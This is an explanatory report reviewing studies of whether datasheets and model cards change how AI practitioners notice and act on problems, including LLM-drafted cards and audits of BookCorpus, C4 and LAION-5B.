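Ten of the 11 participants read at least part of the datasheet without prompting. Three of them remarked on its length and closed it, but came back to it when they had questions about the data. The one participant who didn't read it was also the only one who never raised an issue.

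### How much can 23 people show?

During the task, 64% of the people with a datasheet raised an issue, compared with 33% of those without. The difference is large, but both groups were very small. Fisher's exact test, calculated for this report from the published counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. If the datasheet had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

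A study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Researchers can recruit that many professionals. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 American doctors for *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, in an experiment that randomly varied how much the doctors learned about an AI tool.

A real effect is more plausible because four of the seven people who raised an issue had the datasheet on their screens when they first did so. The other three were looking at the brief or the photographs, which everyone had. That is three of the 11 people in the datasheet group, close to the four of 12 who raised an issue in the other group. The extra mentions therefore came from people who were reading the datasheet at the time, although they might have noticed a problem later without it.

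However, the groups hardly differed on the most obvious flaw, bias in the training data. Five of the 11 people with a datasheet raised it during the task, as did four of the 12 without one.

Some participants may also have been repeating what they had just read, since Boyd's datasheet disclosed two problems. But she counted six occasions when it prompted someone to raise an issue, and three of these came while the person was reading a technical passage. One participant, for example, read that the creators had sampled the images randomly, wondered how representative they were, and recalled that image software often has trouble with skin tones.

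The dissertation's abstract adds that people with datasheets noticed problems earlier. The only evidence for this is that more of them mentioned problems before the interview. Boyd chose not to report the time to the first mention because she often couldn't tell exactly when someone had noticed a problem.

The researcher ran the sessions and classified the comments alone, and she could see from the screen recordings who had a datasheet. Some comments were hard to classify. She counted calling face recognition "scary" as raising an issue, but not mentioning a troubling use without objecting to it. Every participant who made an ambiguous comment clearly raised an issue later, so the totals didn't change. The result would still have been more convincing with a second coder who didn't know which group each person was in.

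The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racism and policing were constantly in the news. Both groups heard the same news, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have made everyone quicker to see the problems with this project. A datasheet might help more, or less, with a subject people have heard little about.

All 12 people without a datasheet named an issue by the end of the interview, so they evidently knew enough to see one. Many may have thought raising one wasn't part of the task. If so, a manager who regularly asks about ethical problems might achieve much of what a datasheet does. But an employee may have to tell a superior that a project is flawed, which is riskier than raising a concern in an interview with a researcher. One participant said people need to be able to speak up "without losing your job".

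### What readers did with the datasheet

The recordings show more clearly than the counts how a datasheet can help. One participant read about confidentiality and worried that the people in the photographs hadn't expected their pictures to be used this way. The participant accepted that the photographs' permissive licences made the use legal, but still had moral concerns about it.

The same participant then asked how the creators had checked that every image contained a face. If they had used an existing face detector, the dataset would contain only faces that such software already finds easily. The participant worked out this problem from a plain description of the images, since the datasheet didn't mention it.

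Another participant joked through the sections on restrictions and confidentiality, repeatedly saying they didn't care. They then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effect on the people in it. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Including the question can therefore inform readers even when no analysis was done. Rondina and colleagues found no such analysis on any of the 100 public dataset pages they examined, so few such pages would give a reader this prompt.

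Some people also thought hard about the problem without a datasheet. Two of those who raised an issue unprompted discussed it for more than seven minutes each, drawing on what they already knew. One cited *Coded Bias*, a project about bias in face recognition, before opening the photographs.

Too few participants volunteered a decision during the task for Boyd to compare the groups. If interview answers also count, four people considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that difference, but participants suggested well over a dozen measures, so one could easily split this way by chance. The only person who considered stopping the project had no datasheet.

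Participants who noticed the bias didn't always propose a sensible remedy. One participant without a datasheet planned to use software to darken the skin in existing photographs. Another, who had a datasheet, considered the same idea but dropped it after realising that facial features differ too. Participants also disagreed about what a balanced dataset would look like, which a datasheet can't settle by describing the existing data. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, others wanted to match the shop's customers or the US population, and one wanted to match the population of criminals.

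### Do readers understand the documents?

Many people who build products with AI models have less technical training than Boyd's participants. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) studied 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The analysts read an ordinary Hugging Face card for a model that labels text as positive or negative.

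Almost half of the participants couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident in their answer. Readers who don't know what a model is for would struggle to judge whether a warning about it matters.

The analysts then tried an interactive card designed by the researchers, with simpler language, charts, warnings and a box for testing sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. But all of them saw the ordinary card first, so they already knew something about the model before they reached the new one. They also liked features that any card could have, such as a short summary at the top.

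The sections on ethics and safety were still difficult in the new version. One analyst asked how they were supposed to know which uses were "unintended". Another noted that "bias" has a technical meaning in machine learning, so a reader may not realise that a warning about it concerns discrimination. One of the ten experts the team had interviewed earlier called vague statements about bias a "cop-out".

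Practitioners in a pilot study described in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) also preferred a reorganised card. When asked which version helped them grasp a model's task quickly, 18 of 21 chose the new card for a general-purpose model, all 21 for a medical model, and 19 of 20 for a creative model. But people can prefer a card without understanding it better, and the researchers caution against treating these results as proof of better work.

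Readers may also misjudge how much they have understood. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave 23 designers, researchers and product managers documentation for a Microsoft model that summarises articles, along with 20 examples of its output. The participants had to design a feature for a social media site whose users were sharing articles they hadn't understood. Only five said they understood the model well.

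Six of the 23 participants had little experience of designing with AI. Five of these six skipped looking through several examples, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of the six felt they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17. The less thorough group's greater confidence is worrying, though the difference comes down to a handful of people and could be chance.

### Can documentation give false reassurance?

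The participant in Boyd's study who worried about the photographs' confidentiality also took some comfort from the datasheet's existence, thinking it might mean that concerns about the data had "been aired". But a datasheet's creators can describe a problem without fixing it, or fail to notice one. A permissive licence can also reassure a reader, even if whoever uploaded the dataset listed the wrong licence.

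Two of the analysts interviewed by Crisan and colleagues were similarly concerned that too much practical guidance on ethics and safety could create a false sense of security, and they opposed adding more. Another analyst said that relying on the model card alone would be a quick way to lose one's job.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports experiments on how patients respond to labels for an AI device used in heart care. Patients were more likely to feel that they had all the information they needed if the label mentioned regulatory approval, oversight by a health professional or the AI's added benefit. These details, along with high performance, also did the most to increase patients' trust and their stated willingness to use the device.

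More trust is appropriate if the device is good and the label is accurate. It becomes false reassurance if people stop asking about something the label leaves out, such as how well the device works for patients like them. The experiments didn't establish how often that happens.

There is only weak evidence that datasheets do harm by reassuring readers. The participant who found the datasheet reassuring still read it critically and spent more than nine minutes discussing the ethical problems, longer than anyone else in the study. Someone less curious might have stopped once they saw that a datasheet existed. Researchers could test this by leaving a known flaw out of a datasheet and checking whether people who receive it are less likely to find the flaw than people who receive no datasheet.

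### From noticing a problem to making a choice

The designers in the study by Liao and colleagues used what they learned about the model's limits. Nine of the 23 planned to treat some articles or outputs differently from others, for example by summarising factual articles but not opinion pieces. One designer read about a weakness with poorly structured articles and chose to ignore it, because few people on the site would share such articles. A study that only counted changes to designs would miss this reasonable use of a warning.

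After the first round of design, the researchers handed out a list of harms the model might cause and the technical fault behind each. Seven participants used it to think of harms specific to their own designs. One wondered whether the model would summarise clickbait best, in which case a feature meant to reduce misinformation might favour clickbait.

After reading the list, participants often objected to using the model at all, though Liao and colleagues don't report how many did. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have objected without reading it. The researchers wrote the list themselves after reviewing the literature and consulting two experts. Most public model cards contain nothing comparable, so the study shows only what unusually good documentation might do.

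Designers may also need a way to try the model and record what they find. In *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) asked eight designers and two product managers to plan an app that teaches vocabulary by naming the objects in a photograph. Each participant used, in random order, an interactive Hugging Face card that let them test the model on pictures and a tool the researchers built. With the card, nobody wrote down or sketched ideas for handling the model's mistakes, although five people discussed patterns in the mistakes aloud. All ten produced such ideas with the tool.

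The comparison strongly favoured the tool. It had a canvas for grouping mistakes and noting what to do about them, and the researchers demonstrated it in detail first. The card had nowhere to save results. The study is therefore stronger evidence that designers benefit from a structured task than that they learn little from a card.

Before building the tool, Moore and colleagues interviewed ten other practitioners and watched them test the same model. One imagined a tourist in a French café and uploaded a picture of a croissant, which the model labelled a cat because it hadn't been trained on croissants. A model card could list every object the model recognises, but a designer would still have to think of unlisted objects that users might photograph, such as a croissant.

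The clearest evidence that disclosure can change a decision comes from a study of a much simpler choice. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 online participants in the UK to choose between two AI models and then use the one they picked. Everyone saw performance ratings of five stars for one model and three for the other. A randomly chosen group also saw energy grades (A to G), which were F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one. In that group, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of participants who didn't see the grades.

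This experiment recorded the choices of people who were shown the information, unlike the download experiment in *What's documented in AI?*. An effect this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who cared more about the environment, but seeing the label influenced choices more than existing attitudes did.

The label also seems to have affected how people judged the model afterwards. Both options secretly ran on GPT-4o mini, yet people who had chosen the three-star version were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer attribute this to a placebo effect, in which people experience the lower quality they expect. But people chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

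The participants weren't practitioners, and they had little to lose by choosing the weaker model, since the session took about ten minutes and paid £1. They also compared two models on only two ratings. A developer choosing a model for a product must weigh many more differences, usually without comparable figures.

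## Does writing documentation change how developers work, and why is it often rushed?

Writing documentation leads some developers to think about ethical problems, but they often leave those thoughts out of the document. None of the main studies of people writing datasheets or model cards reports that the writing changed a real dataset or model. At work, many developers write documentation late and quickly, because it takes hours and mostly helps other people.

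Gebru and colleagues hoped that a datasheet's questions would change projects. For that to happen, a question has to raise an issue the datasheet's author hadn't considered, and the author has to be willing and able to act on the answer. Researchers have mostly studied whether the questions make people think.

### A tool that prompts data scientists as they work

Telling developers about model cards seems to do little to improve their documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 model cards with 30 descriptions of GitHub models that didn't mention model cards. The 50 cards from Hugging Face contained about as much information as the GitHub descriptions, although Hugging Face labels every such page a "model card" and offers lessons on writing one. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Cards from companies, and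 from GitHub projects that had chosen the format, contained more, but developers who choose to write a card may already be more careful.

Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers need encouragement to document a model while they are still building it, so they made a tool called DocML. It is an add-on for JupyterLab, software in which data scientists write "notebooks" that mix code, results and text. DocML opens a panel beside the notebook that lists the sections of a model card. Clicking a section creates a place for it in the notebook, and hovering over its title shows a short description of what belongs there. Some sections also link to good examples. When the author exports the card, DocML points out any sections that are still empty. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so that someone who changes the code can find the text to update.

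The researchers tested DocML in a study of 16 people who had shared a model before, and gave the tool to eight of them, chosen at random. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the code in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card for their choice. They then had another 20 minutes to build a new model from different features of the same data and update the card.

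| What participants did | With DocML (8 people) | Without it (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about ethics in the card | 3 | 0 |
| Corrected two of the three contradictions | 1 | 2 |
| Corrected one of the three | 7 | 6 |

Of the three people who wrote about ethics, one described how the model might affect two particular groups, and the other two noted that it used race and ethnicity. But a technical fault kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Without that person, two of the seven people with DocML wrote about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.2 with or without that person, so the difference could easily be chance.

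The video recordings make a real effect more plausible. Six of the eight people with DocML read its descriptions of the sections, including those on fairness and caveats, while almost everyone without it focused on the algorithm and its tests. DocML also helped most of its users keep the notebook and the card consistent. It didn't help them find existing mistakes, since the two groups corrected almost the same number.

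Bhat and colleagues don't report whether anyone who wrote about race then stopped using it in the model. The second task could have shown this, because participants had to choose new features. The experiment lasted only about an hour, and everyone had just been told about model cards. A data scientist might read every description in the panel in the first week of a job but ignore them after a year.

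### Concerns that people voice but don't write down

In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) compared what people wrote in a model card with what they thought about while filling it in. They asked eight people with postgraduate training in computer science to design an imaginary system for assessing either loan or university applicants. Participants thought aloud as they filled in a model card, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

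Almost four in five of the ethical remarks the researchers identified were spoken rather than written. Participants spoke nine times about people the system might affect, but never mentioned them in the cards. They spoke 14 times about consequences they wanted to avoid, and wrote about them twice. The spoken remarks include interview answers, so the cards didn't prompt all of them.

One participant joked about being "a little unethical" and asking loan applicants for their address, and then included it. The card warned that the model might falsely connect address with income, but didn't present this as an ethical problem. Another participant said they had removed age from the system because using it wasn't fair, but the finished card still listed age as a variable.

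Participants did write some of their concerns in the card. Seven of the eight wanted to limit how much the system could decide by itself, and several wrote that a person should make the final decision. A bank that read this would know not to reject applicants automatically. But a real company would have to pay for a human reviewer, while adding one cost the participants nothing because their system was imaginary.

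All eight participants said they hadn't left out anything relevant. Nunes and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the card was the wrong place for such remarks, or been reluctant to put their views on a sensitive subject in writing. That reluctance would probably be stronger at a company, where customers and lawyers may read the card.

The study can't show how much of the thinking was due to the card, because the researchers had also given everyone a summary of four principles from medical ethics, and no comparison group worked without a card. But whatever prompted the thoughts, participants said more than they wrote down. Studies of published cards therefore probably underestimate how much their authors reflect, and downstream users don't benefit from much of that reflection.

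### What happened when practitioners answered a datasheet's questions

Participants in both experiments worked on tasks the researchers had invented. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company, gave them the datasheet's 51 questions to answer about a dataset from their own recent work, and interviewed them again.

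The questions rarely made participants think about harm. Five answered "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Another objected to speculating about its effects on people, arguing that anyone could abuse any data. Participants mostly wanted to record whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether using it was a good idea. They saw the connection between the questions and responsible AI only after the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once.

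A few participants found the questions useful for thinking. One called them "thought provoking" and began applying them to other datasets. Another liked the idea of colleagues considering such questions even if they couldn't answer them. The paper doesn't describe anyone changing a dataset as a result.

Heger and colleagues warn against treating the exercise as a test of datasheets. They sent participants every question in a 15-page Word file, although Gebru and colleagues advise adapting the list to the project. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that grow continuously, for which datasheets weren't designed. The datasets also already existed, so nobody could answer the questions before collecting the data. The results are better evidence of what happens when a company asks busy staff to document data they already use.

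### Why documentation is late and thin

Only one of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed was detailed throughout. Its author spent five to six hours on the exercise, which also involved noting where the team already kept each piece of information. Other participants spent between half an hour and three hours. One participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

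Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard similar complaints from 24 practitioners in 11 countries, at companies from startups to technology giants. All of them already worked on documentation, so the average developer is probably less keen on it. Some engineers said that documentation didn't count towards performance reviews or promotion. One person who led documentation work at a large company said that authors got very little from their own model cards, since they already knew what was in them.

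Managers face similar incentives. One startup's chief technology officer said the board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager. Companies tended to put other work first unless a law or a customer required documentation.

Putting off documentation makes it harder to write. An author who starts after the model is finished has to reconstruct past decisions from code, old messages and colleagues' memories. One data scientist told Chang and Custis about writing new code to answer each question about a dataset. Another participant was trying to update the documentation of a model that had changed many times within a few months and whose owner had left the company. Changing the model at this stage also takes a lot of work, so the author has less reason to look for problems.

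Developers can complete documentation quickly, without answering any of its questions, by copying another card or linking to a paper. Liu, Li and colleagues found in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) that some Hugging Face cards were barely modified copies of other cards. Of the 132 documents that Bhat and colleagues examined, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points.

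People who write documentation often don't know who will read it. Most participants in Heger and colleagues' study wrote for themselves and didn't explain terms that an outsider wouldn't know. A participant in Chang and Custis's study worried that a long card would become "a wall of documentation" that nobody read, but that a short one wouldn't cover the model's limits. It is hard to choose which risks to explain without knowing what the reader plans to do.

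People filling in a datasheet sometimes don't know the answers. Those who worked with finished datasets often couldn't say how another team had collected the data, and trusted that team to have followed the rules. Those who collected data had trouble describing how others labelled and processed it. No one could have completed the whole datasheet alone, yet only one of the 14 participants asked a colleague for help. The others left blanks or wrote that they were unsure.

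Even people who find a serious problem while writing documentation may have no power to fix it. Some consultants told Chang and Custis that they felt uncertain about telling clients what was ethical, and a few clients had explicitly asked them not to prioritize documentation.

The imbalance can be greater in data labelling, where workers tag images or text for a client. Miceli and colleagues (2021) studied two data companies and interviewed 30 experts who had used or requested such data, according to Nunes and colleagues. They concluded that good documentation requires people to work together to consider the social conditions that shape a dataset. Heger and colleagues explain that Miceli's team wants documentation to cover the unequal power between clients and labellers, as well as the assumptions behind labels such as race and gender.

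Suppose a worker notices that many of the people in a set of photographs don't fit any of the client's racial categories. The worker could report this, but only the client can change the categories. If the client writes the datasheet alone, the problem may not appear in it. A datasheet written with the workers would at least record their objection, though the client could still ignore it.

Teams sometimes start documenting without being told to. One team in the study by Heger and colleagues could not use a valuable dataset because nobody had recorded where it came from. Afterwards the team began keeping its own short datasheet with each dataset. The team changed its behaviour, but it did so to avoid wasting another dataset, and its datasheets covered only the data's origins.

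### Deadlines, required fields and machine-readable formats

Companies have tried to prevent late documentation by making it part of the job. Practitioners told Chang and Custis that some employers required it before a launch review or listed it as a project deliverable. One engineer, whose team assigned documentation like any other task, found it rewarding to mark it as done. Other practitioners kept rough notes on settings and results throughout a project and tidied them up at the end, which takes little effort and prevents information from being lost.

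Developers can meet a documentation requirement without thinking about what they write. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study expected to complete the datasheet "by filling minimal amount of information and still be okay". A launch review could also encourage developers to write all the documentation the week before the review, when the team will be reluctant to reopen its decisions.

Meetings may work better than deadlines because someone reads the document. A product manager at a large company, where staff discussed documents in regular meetings, said people wrote more carefully when they expected questions from colleagues on other teams. Meetings also give writers a chance to raise concerns with colleagues. But Chang and Custis collected people's accounts of what had helped, and they didn't compare teams that used different methods.

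Machine-readable formats also reduce the effort of documentation. Croissant, developed by the industry group MLCommons, is a standard format for describing datasets in a way that software can read. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) point out in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* that search engines such as Google Dataset Search can use structured descriptions of this kind. A fuller description can therefore help people find the dataset, which gives its creator a selfish reason to write one.

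Many dataset creators have already described their data in an academic paper, so Giner-Miguelez and colleagues tested whether language models could turn these papers into structured descriptions. They had the models extract details from 12 papers, such as who labelled the data, how the creators checked the labels and whether there were privacy concerns. GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time and Flan-UL2 69%, but GPT-3.5 was more likely to invent information.

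This saves authors from entering the same facts twice, but doesn't require them to think of anything new. If a paper doesn't mention bias, the bias field in the structured version should be blank. The blank could still be useful, because software could count such gaps across thousands of datasets or remind creators to fill them.

### How well do language models write cards?

Liu, Li and colleagues went further and had language models write whole cards. Their system, CardGen, answers 31 questions about a model, using the paper that introduced it and the description on its GitHub page. CardGen first breaks each question into smaller ones. A language model then predicts which parts of the sources are relevant and drafts an answer, which CardGen uses to search for similar passages. The language model writes the final answer from those passages. For the question on bias, risks and limitations,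 CardGen instructs the language model to act as a "practical ethicist".

The researchers tested seven language models and had people judge the results for 50 randomly chosen cards, alongside the human-written originals. The table gives the scores for the human-written cards and the three best models.

| Author of the card | Completeness | Accuracy | Quality of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.92 | 6.66 | 6.13 |
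| Claude 3 Opus | 7.28 | 6.56 | 6.75 |
| GPT-4 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 5.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 4.51 | 4.28 |

On each measure, the scores for all eight versions add up to 36, the sum of the ranks 1 to 8, so they are almost certainly average ranks, with 8 the best. They show that people usually found the generated cards more complete. They don't show how many errors any card contained, since a card could rank first for accuracy and still have several mistakes.

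The human-written cards ranked only a tenth of a rank higher on accuracy than Claude 3 Opus's. They were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The researchers report that all the language models invented some facts and links.

The errors were more common in some sections than in others. In a separate test, GPT-4 rated how well the source passages supported each generated answer, with 100 meaning full support. Claude 3 Opus scored 85 for its summaries of test results but 71 for its answers on bias, risks and limitations. GPT-4 scored 86 and 64, and GPT-3.5 scored 83 and 55. This is probably because papers describe their results at length and say less about risks. The passages that CardGen found were also less relevant to the question about risks, so the language models had less relevant information but still wrote an answer.

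Liu, Li and colleagues also warn that a generated card will repeat any exaggerated claims in the original paper. If many developers rely on such a system, their cards may become similar and omit problems that the sources don't discuss.

These language models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would almost certainly make fewer mistakes. Developers have also started to use such drafts. *BenchmarkCards* (2024), a project to document the standard tests used on language models, produced its first drafts with GPT-4o-mini. The project then interviewed and surveyed people, which can show whether they like the cards but not whether drafting with a language model changes what an author notices.

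More recent tools still work best for simple facts. In 2025, experts had to check the results from Wan and colleagues' search program, and the tool Erfan and colleagues used in 2026 often produced little or nothing on limitations.

A better language model can fix invented links, but the documentation it writes will still lack the results of tests nobody ran and concerns that developers mentioned to colleagues but never wrote down. Nunes and colleagues found many such concerns.

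### Does automation remove the reflection?

The main objection to automatic drafting is that it fills in the form without making anyone think. Software has already filled in the carbon emissions section of hundreds of cards on Hugging Face. Heger and colleagues found that practitioners wanted as much automation as possible, but they advised designers not to "automate away responsibility".

Many developers may lose little when a language model writes their documentation, because they don't reflect much when they write it themselves. Some would have copied another card or left the limitations section blank. Downstream users may gain a readable summary of the paper. Developers like the participant who found the datasheet thought-provoking lose the most, but they seem to be a minority.

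But automation can also hide the fact that nobody thought about the risks. A careful reader who sees a blank section knows to ask questions or run their own tests, but a fluent paragraph on possible bias may reassure them, even if its only source is a language model's general knowledge. A note on whether the developer had checked such paragraphs would help readers.

It therefore makes sense to have software fill in only simple facts, such as licences and test scores. Questions about consent, unsuitable uses and who might be harmed need an answer from someone who knows the project and can change it.

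Language models could ask developers those questions rather than answer them. Participants in the study by Nunes and colleagues didn't write about the people their systems would affect, but had useful things to say when an interviewer asked. Heger and colleagues suggest similar follow-up questions. For example, if a creator states that a dataset records people's race, the form could include a question about whether uneven numbers might make a model less accurate for some groups, and link to ways of testing for this.

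Researchers could compare these approaches by randomly assigning teams at the start of a project to write a card themselves, edit a generated draft or answer questions generated by a language model. The researchers would need to track which data and features each team used, as well as what it wrote, because a team that dropped a harmful feature without documenting the change would otherwise look the same as one that never noticed the feature.

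## Has documentation caught harmful training data?

Outsiders have found serious faults in two widely used text datasets by writing the documentation that the makers hadn't, but by then developers had trained major models on both. In the best-known cases involving harmful images, people found the problem by examining the data. One of those image datasets already had a full datasheet, which didn't mention the problem.

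Documenting a dataset means writing down what somebody knows about it, while auditing means testing the data, for example by searching it for slurs or comparing its images with known illegal ones. The two overlap because a careful author may have to run tests to answer a datasheet's questions, but an author can answer most of them without examining the data.

### A late datasheet for BookCorpus

In about 2014, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced BookCorpus, a collection of e-books they had copied from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Google later trained BERT on it, and OpenAI used it for its early GPT models. The researchers' own description of the dataset was a paragraph and six statistics in a research paper, which gave the number of books as 11,038.

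Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, answered the datasheet's questions themselves. One question is about errors and redundancies, so they compared the files and found only 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. Another 98 files were empty. Romance novels made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021.

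The text also contained many copyright notices. A notice that readers who hadn't bought the book should return to Smashwords and buy a copy appeared 788 times. Another, that the book could not be redistributed for commercial or non-commercial purposes, appeared 111 times. Some of these probably come from duplicate books, so the counts don't show how many authors had objected. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated the terms of many books, though they left the legal details to copyright experts.

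This is the clearest public example of a datasheet's questions leading someone to problems in a dataset. Bandy and Vincent used the questions as a list of things to check, and the checks were simple enough that the dataset's makers could have done them before release. However, one of the problems was already public. In 2016 Richard Lea, a journalist at *The Guardian*, reported that the researchers never asked the authors for permission. One author told him, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

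The BookCorpus datasheet came too late to change much. The dataset's makers had already stopped distributing it, and Bandy and Vincent got their copy through a security flaw in the makers' website. Other people had built a replacement, BookCorpusOpen, by collecting about 18,000 books from Smashwords in the same way, and the Pile, a larger collection of training text, already included it. Bandy and Vincent don't report that anyone withdrew a dataset or model because of their findings. They left the datasheet's question about unsuitable uses to future work and advised caution.

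### What C4's word filter removed

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) contains 365 million documents from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. Google used it to train the language model T5. C4's makers published the code for building it but not the dataset itself, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran the code, published the resulting dataset and described its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

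Dodge and colleagues' most important finding was about text removed from C4. The dataset's makers had filtered out every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which included "sex". Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The filter also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Software trained on tweets classified each document's dialect, and it will have exaggerated the gap if it treats swear words as a sign of African American English. The filter was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation, even though many of them, including some about same-sex marriage, weren't offensive.

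The dataset's makers had described the filter accurately, and the word list was public. A careful reader might have guessed that the filter would remove some harmless pages, but only a test could show which groups would lose the most text. Most of what Dodge and colleagues call documentation is an audit. They followed their own plan because much of the usual documentation advice doesn't suit web text; for example, nobody can say who wrote each of 365 million documents.

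Dodge and colleagues advised against such word lists and published a version of C4 without the filter, so later developers could choose the fuller text. They thought C4 probably also contained personal information and copyrighted material, but didn't measure how much.

### What LAION-5B's datasheet said about harmful images

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each paired with the image's accompanying text. The non-profit LAION released it in 2022, with Hugging Face and Stability AI as sponsors. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how the dataset was built, and its supplement contains a datasheet with 59 numbered questions. The dataset's makers wrote this datasheet, unlike the documentation of BookCorpus and C4, and it is unusually frank.

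| Subject of the question | LAION's answer |
|---|---|
| Offensive or disturbing content | The data include sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, which LAION kept and tagged |
| Consent | Website owners consent by allowing automated copying, but people in the photographs may not have agreed |
| Ethical review | A university said the work needed no review, and the conference's ethics review found no serious issues |
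| Unsuitable uses | Any product built on the data as they stand, and military or surveillance work |

The datasheet doesn't mention images of child sexual abuse. Schuhmann and colleagues write in the main paper that they used an automatic filter to remove illegal content, and warn that such filters are "far from perfect". They tagged other harmful images instead of deleting them so that researchers could study them. Their software marked about 3% of the images as sexual.

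404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders knew abuse images could get into its data. LAION had also described its filters against such images in an August 2021 announcement, so it wasn't hiding the risk. But a cautious developer would have looked for the risk in the datasheet and found only a general statement about disturbing content.

The supplement is also inconsistent about safety. The datasheet tells users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe dataset. A few pages later, the supplement states that the tags remove almost all unsafe results and give confidence that an image generator trained on the data won't produce unexpectedly unsafe pictures.

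LAION's strongest warning also failed to prevent the use it described. The datasheet calls putting models trained on the uncurated data into production "neither safe nor responsible". Yet developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of LAION-5B, and Schuhmann and colleagues present it as an example of what the dataset can do. The developers chose those parts for language, resolution and attractiveness, which doesn't make them safe, even if it means the developers didn't use the whole dataset "as is".

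### How auditors found the abuse images

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports the Stanford Internet Observatory's audit of LAION-5B. Software compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so the researchers didn't have to view them. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could.

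The audit found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. The most commonly cited figure, 1,008, counts the links that still worked and led to confirmed or likely abuse images. That is about one link in 5.8 million. Someone checking 1,000 randomly chosen images a day would need about 16 years, on average, to find one. The true number may be higher, because fingerprinting mainly detects images already known to child-protection organisations.

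Developers noticed some of the images before Stanford did and had been pointing them out in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). LAION had asked users to report harmful content, but it withdrew the dataset only on 19 December 2023, when the Stanford report came out. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from the press one day earlier, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months.

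LAION then compared its links with 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit on the known abuse images, because many of the links had probably stopped working. Human Rights Watch had also reported photographs that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed the links to those. On 30 August 2024 it released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links.

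The clean-up also showed that LAION's own software had given the great majority of the matched images a probability above 0.99 of being unsafe. Deleting the images the software tagged as sexual would have removed most of the abuse images. The datasheet disclosed LAION's decision to keep tagged images, but neither this disclosure nor the conference's ethics review led LAION to reverse it.

The audit, by contrast, changed LAION's practice. Re-LAION-5B leaves out images with very high scores if their text also contains suspicious keywords, and a stricter version leaves out most sexual images. LAION now says that filters alone can't reliably keep abuse images out, and advises anyone who collects images from the web to check them against lists of fingerprints of known abuse images. Later developers have built on the cleaned data. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models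 (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, describes a dataset made from it.

### Why a datasheet can miss what an audit finds

Documentation can only record what its author knows, and LAION's makers couldn't have found the abuse images by looking through a sample. In many countries, it would also have been illegal for them to collect such images in order to check. Honesty and reflection would not have been enough, because they needed lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which child-protection organisations share only with approved partners.

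The datasheet's question is also broad. It asks whether data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". LAION truthfully answered yes, but that answer would also be true of a dataset with some swearing or one with evidence of crimes against children. A more specific question would ask whether the makers had compared every image with a list of known abuse images, which list they used and when. Makers who hadn't done this would have to answer "no", and readers would know what remained unchecked.

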